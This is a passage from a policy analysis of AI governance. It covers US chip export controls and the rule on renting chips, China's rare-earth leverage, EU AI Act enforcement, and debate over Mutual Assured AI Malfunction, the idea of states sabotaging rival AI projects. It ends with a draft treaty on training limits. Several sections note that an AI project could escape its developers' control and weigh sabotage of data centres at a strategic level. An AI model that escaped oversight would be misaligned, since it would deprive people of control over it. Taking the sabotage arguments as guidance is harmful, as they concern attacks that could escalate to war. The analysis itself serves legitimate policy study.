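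| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China |
| November 2026 | Controls on renting chips to Chinese companies, and formal repeal of the Diffusion Rule |

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) made the Biden-era changes to export controls up to 2024. The more ambitious Diffusion Rule would have given close allies nearly free access to chips and limited access for most other countries. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries and companies that accepted security conditions. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025,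 just before companies had to start complying.

In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best. The Federal Register (2026) published the conditions in January. For each chip, a seller could ship China at most half the number it had shipped to customers in the United States, and the sales could not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and Chinese buyers had to screen anyone who used them remotely. The United States also collected a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the country.

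BIS presented the sales as consistent with keeping US technological superiority. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for them by arguing that a ban would help Chinese chipmakers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that the head of BIS had pressed his staff to speed up approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

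By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, all of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found that deliveries were still negligible in July. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them in, to protect its own chipmakers. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and users get 40% of that in practice, all 600,000 linked together would do 10²⁶ FLOP in about five days. That total is five times the compute of the largest known Chinese training run.

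Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of H200-family products to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could rent them. As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there sold computing time to customers in China. Some chips probably went on to China illegally, but companies had little need to smuggle them while renting appeared to be lawful, since BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export.

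BIS reversed that position in a rule released in mid-November 2026. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre, wherever it is, now needs a licence if they know the centre will give more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS (2026) said that data centres in third countries must not be a way around the controls on shipping chips. The agency credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interpreted that credit as a sign of disagreement inside the government. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Trump met Xi in Shenzhen the same day.

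The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS calculates a chip's units by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which makes 16,000 units. About 750 H100s therefore reach the limit. Running at 40% of their top speed, they would take more than two years to do as much computation as the largest known Chinese training run. A Chinese company can no longer train a frontier model on rented chips without a licence, unless it finds a data centre willing to break the rule. It could still rent a few hundred chips in each of several unconnected data centres, which would be enough to serve many users of a finished model.

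The rule also covers chips already abroad. A data centre in Johor that bought its chips lawfully in 2024 needs Washington's permission before it gives a large Chinese customer access to them, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Centres that already have such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that even a small American component can bring a foreign-made server under the rule. Suppliers also need licences to send the chips to Brazil or the four South-East Asian countries, unless the buyer is an American company and the supplier files monthly reports. Those reports could later help anyone who has to track chips for a treaty.

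WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal power to do all this. BIS itself had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which never became law. The June order against Anthropic left much the same question about remote use unanswered.

The rule may cost American companies less than it seems. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reported that the investment bank Jefferies forecast a loss of $44 billion to $62 billion in Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year, but that Nvidia said other customers were waiting for every chip it could make. Countries that let companies evade the rule could face import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the proper chip restrictions were now in place and the government needed no more.

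### A slower rival or a self-sufficient one

The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI, but by how much is unclear. Known Chinese training runs have been fairly small, and the best Chinese open-weight models trail the American frontier by several months. A chip shortage would produce both results. But Chinese developers were renting foreign chips throughout this period, and some may have learned from American models by distillation. The gap therefore shows, at most, that four years of leaky controls did not stop China from following closely, and it can't be used to estimate what strict controls would do.

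CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* uses data on chip-making equipment companies to test the most common objection to the controls, that they speed up China's efforts to do without American technology. Beijing set a goal of chip self-sufficiency in 2006 and published market-share targets for Chinese equipment makers in 2015, three years before Washington began the current era of controls by cutting off the telecommunications company ZTE. China also came to dominate solar panels without American export controls to spur it on. Research spending by Chinese equipment firms grew very fast both before and after the controls, though slightly more slowly after 2021.

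CSIS finds that the controls increased China's wish for independence. Xi treated the ZTE case as a turning point. In 2019 the memory-chip maker YMTC and its suppliers put more than 800 people to work on removing American technology from its production because they feared future controls, although no significant American control applied to YMTC at the time. But China still depended on foreign equipment in 2023, when Chinese firms supplied only about 10% to 15% of the equipment that chip factories in China bought, nearly all of it for older kinds of chip.

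Chinese factories also stocked up on equipment. Controls lose some of their effect when buyers expect them and can stockpile in advance. Sales by the three largest American equipment makers grew faster in China than elsewhere every year from 2016 to 2024, most likely because customers expected tighter controls and bought early. By 2024, industry executives were saying that many of the machines they had sold to China had not yet been installed.

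The CSIS data end in 2024, and later events strengthen the objection. When the United States offered the H200, the Chinese government kept most of the chips out, although Chinese companies wanted them. If it had expected to depend on American chips indefinitely, it would have taken as many as it could get.

The value of the controls depends on when AI becomes decisive. If that happens within a few years, while China still lacks enough good chips of its own, the controls will have held back a rival when it mattered. If it takes fifteen years, China may have an independent chip industry, and the United States will have used up its best means of pressure early.

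### Bargaining from a lead

Supporters of the controls want the United States to stay ahead, and some of them want to use that lead to get an agreement. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the country needed as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. In an October 2024 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that democracies delay their adversaries' access to chips, gain a clear advantage in AI, and then offer to share its benefits with countries that accepted their terms. Eventually, he argued, even the adversaries would be better off accepting.

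This plan is attractive because a state with a comfortable lead can slow down for safety without being overtaken. Washington could also offer to relax the chip controls in return for verified limits on training.

The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons in 1946 and still did not get an agreement, which counts against the idea that chip export controls could bring China to one on AI. China would also have to believe that the controls would end if it agreed. American officials have described them as a response to China's military modernisation and human rights record, and no AI agreement would settle those complaints.

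So far, the United States has not tried to make such a trade either. It relaxed the export control on the H200 in return for a tariff and to benefit American chipmakers, without asking China to limit its AI development. In November it tightened the rules again, and Bessent spoke of staying ahead as an end in itself.

### China's hold over rare earths

China mines most of the world's rare earths and refines more than 90% of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Refining is harder to replace than mining because the ores are fairly widespread, but separating the metals is difficult, dirty work that Chinese companies have done for decades. Two of the metals, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets keep their strength when hot, so makers of electric cars, wind turbines and missiles need them.

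When Washington extended its controls on chip-making equipment in December 2024, China responded by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and weapons. In April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs on nearly every country, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. In May, Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week because the new rules had left it short of magnets.

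On 9 October 2025 China extended its controls to five more rare earths, along with processing equipment and battery materials, and for the first time claimed control over goods made in other countries. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export a product if controlled Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the product's value. Beijing would review applications case by case if the materials were for making advanced chips or for AI research with military potential. The scheme closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule.

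The United States had provoked China's October controls ten days earlier by extending its trade blacklist to any company at least half-owned by firms already on it. Trump responded to the controls by threatening an extra 100% tariff. He and Xi then met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed on a truce. China suspended its October controls for a year, and soon afterwards it also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The United States suspended the ownership rule for a year, lowered a tariff and removed its new fees on Chinese ships.

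The licences of April 2025 stayed in force. China also kept its ban on selling the three other minerals to American military users.

On 9 November 2026, a day before its suspension of new rare earth controls was due to expire, China extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027 (Reuters, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Washington and Beijing also extended the rest of their truce, according to Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). About two weeks later, China extended its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund called this an extension of the pause and "not an elimination" of the controls.

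### How far the threat deterred Washington

The truce of 2025 is good evidence that another state can make the United States change course. After Washington adopted an export control, China threatened to restrict rare earth exports, which would have hurt American factories within weeks. Washington agreed to suspend the control a month after adopting it. No international body was involved. The two governments were also bargaining over tariffs and farm exports, so rare earths were not the only cause of the suspension, but they are the most likely reason for it.

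Events in November 2026 suggest otherwise. China extended the suspension by only two months, which left it free to restore the controls in January. Despite this threat, BIS released its rule against renting chips a week later. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures, but eight days after the rule's release it extended the pause on gallium, germanium and antimony. The next day, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods.

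China may be saving its leverage for the trade negotiations, or it may have concluded that the drawbacks of using it again are too great. Carrying out a threat of this kind weakens it, because each time Beijing cuts off supplies, other countries have more reason to open mines and refineries, just as American controls gave Chinese companies a reason to develop their own machines. Pax Silica, the American-led group of supplier countries, already covers minerals.

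Neither episode was about AI development itself. China used rare earths to get rid of trade restrictions, and has never offered to lift its controls if the United States halts a training run or withholds a model. Such a demand would be harder to enforce. BIS publishes its rules, so Beijing can respond on the same day, but it might not hear of a secret training run until the model was finished. A government also has more to gain from a powerful model than from a rule about subsidiaries. It may suspend the rule to keep its car factories open, but if it expects a model to give it a decisive military advantage, it may put up with a year of magnet shortages.

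Chinese pressure could still work against slower projects such as data centres. These take years to build and need a steady supply of chips and electrical equipment, so a shortage of materials might delay them, but it would not affect models that already exist.

### The European Union's powers over models

The EU is the only multinational body with legal power over frontier models, and that power covers only models that companies offer in its market. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents, since 2 August 2025. Every developer must document its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A developer whose model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, must also test it for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.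 Publishing the weights does not exempt such a model.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents, test a model itself and order the developer to make changes. Its strongest power is to restrict a model's availability in the EU (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

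Losing the European market would cost a large company more than the fine. A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €50 billion, a fifth of it from Europe, could be fined at most €1.5 billion, but exclusion would cost it €10 billion in sales every year.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* to 24 August. One set asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Chinese companies also received requests, according to the news site Arab48, which reported in October that the Commission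 was still reviewing the replies. A request does not mean a company has broken the law, but if the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can then test the model.

The Commission can thus ask American and Chinese developers for information that the UN's scientific panel cannot demand from anyone. But the Commission has not yet shown that it would take a leading model off the market.

### American pressure and the limits of a market

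Washington has opposed European rules for its technology companies since before the Commission could enforce the AI Act. In April 2025 the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to its draft code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's rules on general-purpose models. That August Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American companies. He objected mostly to taxes and rules for online platforms, but the threat was broad enough to cover AI rules.

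The pressure has had mixed results. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and later. European companies had also asked for a delay, so American pressure does not fully explain it. The EU's powers over general-purpose models, which matter most to American developers, took effect on schedule. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had signed the code of practice, though Meta refused.

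Closing the European market would also hurt European users, which makes the threat awkward to carry out. When Fable 5 became unavailable in June, European governments asked for it back. A commissioner who banned a similar model would impose the same loss on European companies, and some of them would blame Brussels.

Europe's strongest means of pressure on the United States may be ASML rather than the AI Act. The factories that make Nvidia's chips need ASML's machines to produce the most advanced ones. But the machines contain essential American parts, and Washington could retaliate by withholding those parts. Stopping supply of the machines would also cut off the chips that Europe needs for its own data centres. So far, the Dutch government has used its control over ASML's exports only to support American policy.

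Even if the Commission used all its powers, it could only decide what companies may offer in Europe. A developer might meet European standards everywhere because running two versions of a model is expensive, and the Act would then improve safety well beyond the EU. The developer might equally launch in the United States and Asia but not in Europe. If it published the weights, anyone could download them from servers abroad, including Europeans and people planning to attack a European hospital.

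The EU AI Act does not stop a company from training a model in Texas or Hangzhou and using it only there. It also exempts AI used exclusively for military or national security purposes. A government that built a frontier model for its own armed forces would therefore not risk European fines or the loss of European customers.

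## Threats of sabotage as a deterrent: Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states threaten to disable rival AI projects, a harsher deterrent than economic pressure. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data, when the paper was published. They argue that a state trying to become the first and only one with superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and that if every state expects this, none will try. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War balance in which a nuclear attack by either side would have brought devastating retaliation.

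In 2023, before MAIM was proposed, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce an international moratorium. MAIM, at least in its simplest form, can work without any agreement.

### A forecast and a recommendation

The argument has five premises: rivals would see a bid for superintelligence as an intolerable threat, they would detect it in time, they could disable the project, they could do so without starting a larger war, and the state considering the bid would believe all this beforehand.

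The proposal is partly a forecast and partly advice. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt expected MAIM to become "the default regime" and urged the United States to make its own threat clear. The advice could be wrong even if the forecast is right, since states might sabotage each other's projects with terrible results. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the advice as a way to make the threats more orderly. States would discuss which projects they could not tolerate, try mild sabotage before anything worse, accept inspection, and avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that rivals panic.

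In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates how likely the forecast is to hold if China tries to stop the United States. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that Washington will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The result is sensitive to his guesses, because raising each by ten percentage points would make it 39%.

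### Whether rivals would fear for their survival

Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists would develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. The most likely route to this advantage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. This could turn a small lead into a large one. If automated research went ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at ordinary speed. Rivals would also have reason to fear a state with good intentions, because it might lose control of the AI it built.

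Mazarr, a strategist at the American policy research organisation RAND, doubts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that any such moment will come. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others. Scientific discoveries would still have to be tested and weapons manufactured, so a better model would not immediately make a state more powerful. Delaney adds that governments can keep nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks, and that dozens of warheads might survive even a clever attempt to disable them. China might also steal the leading model's weights, which would prevent a large gap.

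Whether rivals strike depends on whether their leaders believe defeat is near, and so far they do not seem to. Mazarr reports that American officials expect to stay ahead, while Chinese experts see a slow contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. The two governments spent the autumn of 2026 discussing tests and incident reports, which is not how states usually respond to a threat to their survival. But leaders could change their minds quickly if automated research visibly sped up. Their intelligence agencies don't need to wait for that because, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, they already have the job of spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt rivals' technology.

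### Unclear red lines and unreliable warnings

Hendrycks has proposed making fully automated AI research by thousands of AIs a red line, meaning a step that would trigger sabotage. He thinks such a project would probably take months to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice and interrupt it.

David Abecassis disagrees in *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He lists conditions a deterrent has to meet and finds MAIM weakest on its red lines. A state that waited for fully automated research before attacking might have only days or weeks left to act. Its rival could also reach that point by "salami slicing", or taking steps so small that none seems to justify an attack. Each new model helps researchers a little more than the last, and a model built for ordinary programming also gets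 better at AI research. Even developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do, and they can improve it after training.

Inspections would help, but Abecassis finds the proposed way of getting them circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors say the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when its rival has crossed the line and so cannot make a convincing threat. It could threaten something easier to find, such as unrelated industry, but then it would be blackmailing its rival for information it could hardly trust.

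Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a deterrent does not need a precise line. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where that limit lies. Laws use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence behaviour. Both comparisons have weaknesses. Everyone would notice a cyberattack that suddenly shut down a power grid, but they might not notice AI research gradually speeding up. Courts can settle disputes about what is reasonable, but Washington and Beijing have no court to settle disputes about training runs.

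Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that a state might miss a real breakthrough, or misread ordinary work as one and attack for nothing. False alarms may be the more common error if real bids for AI dominance are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival makes a bid in a given year, and that intelligence agencies would notice 90% of real bids but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Each year would then have a 4.5% chance of a real alarm and a 9.5% chance of a false one, so about two in three alarms would be false. With error rates like these, a state would need much better evidence than a single warning before it attacked.

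*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that security at AI laboratories would have to be strong enough to keep models from criminals and terrorists, but weak enough for rival states to see inside and interfere. That balance would be hard to achieve deliberately. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should stop short of the highest security level, but a company that took this advice would also make its models easier for a foreign state to steal.

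### Dispersed or protected computing

Hendrycks and Khoja think states can already disable a frontier AI project. Training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, and security at most laboratories is poor. Protecting the buildings and laboratories would take years and money that a developer racing its rivals would rather spend on research.

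Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, reply that a developer could spread training over several sites, move it after an attack or build in protected places. Abecassis points out that developers watch training closely and can restore a saved copy if something spoils it. He cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged machines in Iran's nuclear programme but probably affected only about 11% of those it could have. In the war games he has seen, sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never stopped them. This is weak evidence, because the players had to guess how well sabotage works.

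Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, had earlier argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. That would be true of an attempt to destroy a whole industry. Interrupting one training run at one enormous site is a smaller task, though it would cause a shorter delay.

A short delay may not deter anyone. Rehman and his colleagues noted that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. In the earlier calculation, a state that faced no penalty beyond losing its project was deterred only if the others could stop the project more than 80% of the time. Threatening something beyond the project would add a penalty, but it would also bring the two countries closer to war.

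Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to deter. A determined state would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might choose methods less likely to provoke an attack. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to buy time, but it is a much weaker claim than that no state would make a bid for AI dominance.

Protecting AI projects from sabotage could also make attacks worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers secured their projects against subtler interference, rivals could threaten only physical attack, which would be unstable. Supporters of MAIM therefore want data centres to stay vulnerable. Delaney adds that building them far from cities and military bases would reduce the deaths from an attack and the pressure to retaliate.

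### Keeping an attack limited, and making the threat credible

Nuclear-armed states have avoided major direct wars with each other, and an attack on American data centres would put that record at risk. Wildeford and Delaney cite America's 2018 nuclear policy, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Data centres also serve banks, hospitals and armed forces, so damage to one could look like the start of a wider war. China's leaders might prefer to risk future American dominance than to risk nuclear war now.

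The usual answer is to escalate gradually. China would begin with small acts of interference, giving the United States time to negotiate before anything worse happened. These acts might also persuade Washington that Beijing was serious. Words alone might not, because China has issued many "final warnings" and followed them with little action. But an American president who gave way could look weak at home. Washington could also promise massive retaliation in advance, using the same logic of deterrence against China.

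Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it, and that early attacks can show a rival that it has crossed a line. It is hard for one attack to be both anonymous and a clear warning. If a training run fails for no obvious reason, the engineers may blame a software fault, and their government will not learn what it must stop doing. To make the warning clear, the attacker would have to admit responsibility, at least privately, and would then face the retaliation that secrecy was meant to avoid.

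### The difference from nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks and Khoja describe the comparison with MAD as a teaching aid, and complain that critics judge MAIM by rules made for nuclear retaliation. They have a point, since MAD survived while some of its own assumptions were under strain. The differences between MAIM and MAD still matter, because they affect whether a worried government can safely wait.

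| | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | Progress towards superintelligence |
| How visible the trigger is | Usually unmistakable | Partly visible, through spying or inspection |
| What the response does | Devastates the attacker's country | Probably delays a project |
| The danger in waiting | Small, if enough weapons would survive an attack | Large, if the rival may soon be able to block sabotage |

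A government that could retaliate after a nuclear attack had little need to strike first. Mazarr says MAIM reverses this logic, because each side would have to act before the other succeeded. He, Rehman and Mueller warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Protection could encourage an early strike, as another example with invented numbers shows. A government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is making a bid for superintelligence, and expects to know for certain in a year. A successful bid would do the government 100 units of harm. An attack would do it 15 units of harm, through retaliation and the risk of war, and would have a 60% chance of stopping the bid. The expected harm from attacking now is 27 units, which is 15 from the attack itself plus 12 from the chance that the bid is real and the attack fails. If an attack would work just as well next year, the expected harm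 from waiting is only 16.5, because the government would attack only if the bid proved real. But if the rival will be better protected by then, and an attack would have only a 20% chance of success, the expected harm from waiting is 28.5. In that case the government does better to attack now, even though it thinks the bid is probably not real.

This supports the advice to keep projects vulnerable, but a state can't easily prove that it will leave its data centres exposed next year. The leading state might also strike first. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider whether states might go to war to secure the gains from AI for themselves, as well as to deny them to rivals.

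Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, with or without MAIM. This is a fair defence of their forecast, but to support their advice they also need to argue that organised threats would be safer than the alternatives.

RAND researchers have proposed alternatives that would make sabotage harder. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States watches foreign progress closely, keeps up in development, and disperses and protects its own systems. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience and would not restrict AI progress at all. If Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, these plans look safer than MAIM. But if one project might suddenly pull far ahead or escape control, its rivals would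 have no agreed way to stop it, and the recommended protections would make stopping it harder.

Abecassis prefers to keep deterrence but set the limits earlier, on advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. Outsiders can see these more easily, and states would have more time to respond to a breach. But states would also give up some useful AI, which makes such limits hard to impose by threat alone.

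### Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor

Israel tried this kind of enforcement in 1981. It believed that Iraq would use Osirak, a research reactor bought from France, to make plutonium for a bomb. On 7 June Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. Israel said it had to act before the reactor started up, because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material. A rival's plans to protect its data centres would create the same pressure to strike before the chance disappeared.

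Osirak was also a far easier target than a modern AI industry. The reactor was foreign-supplied and housed in a single building above ground, and Iraq could neither replace it quickly nor retaliate with nuclear weapons. Iraq was already at war with Iran, whose own air raid on the site the previous September had done little damage.

Twelve days after the Israeli attack, the Security Council, including the United States, condemned it unanimously. In Resolution 487, the Council called the attack a clear violation of the UN Charter and said Iraq was entitled to redress. It also called the attack a serious threat to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection system, since Iraq had joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspectors, whereas Israel had not joined. The Council imposed no sanctions. The United States held back some fighter aircraft Israel had ordered, but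 only for about two months.

Historians still dispute whether the attack slowed Iraq's weapons programme or spurred it on. Those who think the attack worked point out that Iraq lost its most direct route to plutonium and had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, later thanked the Israeli air force's former commander for making the war easier.

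The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the attack had the opposite effect. In her account, Iraq had been moving towards a weapons option without a firm programme, and the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium while French engineers and international inspectors were monitoring it. After the attack, Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to lead a secret effort to enrich uranium, with far more staff and money. Foreign intelligence agencies missed much of it, and inspectors uncovered its full extent only after the 1991 war.

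Both accounts may be partly right. The attack could have delayed Iraq by several years on one route while making it more determined to find another. Nobody can know how far the reactor would have taken Iraq, but the programme that followed was clearly harder to monitor. Similarly, a government that lost a large AI data centre could move its researchers and saved models to smaller, hidden sites, and unlike Iraq it would not have to start again with a different technology.

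### The law on preventive force

Rehman and his colleagues call MAIM "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this description fits the bid for dominance better, and that sabotage would be self-defence. Even if they are right about who is to blame, a state that punishes another for acting without approval would be doing the same, since it would decide alone that the danger was real, choose the response and carry it out.

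Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. The International Court of Justice explained in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that threatening force is unlawful if using it in the same circumstances would be. A government that publicly promised to bomb a rival's data centres could therefore break the Charter even if it never attacked.

Its main defence would be Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state need not wait to be attacked if an attack is imminent. They often cite the *Caroline* dispute, which followed a British raid on an American steamer in 1837. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Preventive force, used against a danger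 that may appear later, has much less support. In 2004 a panel of experts appointed by the UN secretary-general advised states with good evidence for preventive action to take that evidence to the Security Council.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war. Under present law, a training run is not an armed attack. Some lawyers think a state may use force when it has its last chance to defend itself, which would strengthen the case for force if a rival's first use of superintelligence might make defence impossible. But they would still want evidence that an attack was coming, and being ahead in AI does not prove an intention to attack.

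Cyber sabotage is harder to classify. If it destroyed machinery or killed people, many lawyers would treat it as force. They disagree about whether an operation that only spoiled a training run would count as force, though it could still violate the other state's sovereignty. A state may sometimes respond to another's illegal act with a countermeasure, an otherwise illegal step that does not involve force, but a lawful training run would not justify one.

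A missile strike on a data centre would probably count as an armed attack, and would give the victim a right to defend itself with force. The law would then favour the state that had made the bid for superintelligence. The Security Council could authorise an attack, but the United States or China could veto the authorisation.

The target might also be in a third country. Chinese companies have rented American chips in Malaysia, so an attack meant to stop a Chinese project could hit Malaysian territory and workers. Malaysia could not realistically make a similar threat in return. Only a few states could carry out such attacks, and most of them are the states whose AI projects MAIM is supposed to restrain.

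Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change as governments understand what superintelligence could do. They compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. If enough states came to accept such attacks, the law might eventually permit them. But any new rule would apply to every state, so a government that claimed the right to bomb a data centre in Hangzhou would have to accept the same argument about one in Texas.

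## A draft treaty against superintelligence, and how compliance could be checked

When states deter each other with threats of sabotage, each decides for itself when a rival has gone too far. A treaty could set the limits in advance and give inspectors the right to check compliance. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a full draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to control it, which they think could take decades.

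The drafters base their case on the probability of a catastrophe. In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more. These are opinions about a technology that does not exist yet, so the true probability could be far lower or higher. The drafters argue that no other industry would be allowed to take a 10% risk of killing everyone. They concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign.

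### Limits on training

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It limits training compute because nobody could safely test a model against that definition or can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
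| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions such as medical technology or self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, well below today's frontier. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that much, and the largest known Chinese training run took twenty times as much. The EU's threshold for "systemic risk" is ten times the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same compute.

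Under the draft treaty, people could keep using the models they already have. The draft does not recall open weights, since nobody could find all the copies, but it limits how much anyone may train those models further. In August 2025 the drafters thought that running existing models would do little to bring superintelligence closer. They warned that if models became able to automate much of AI research, a treaty would also have to control what people use models for, which would take far more intrusive monitoring.

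### Registering chips and restricting research

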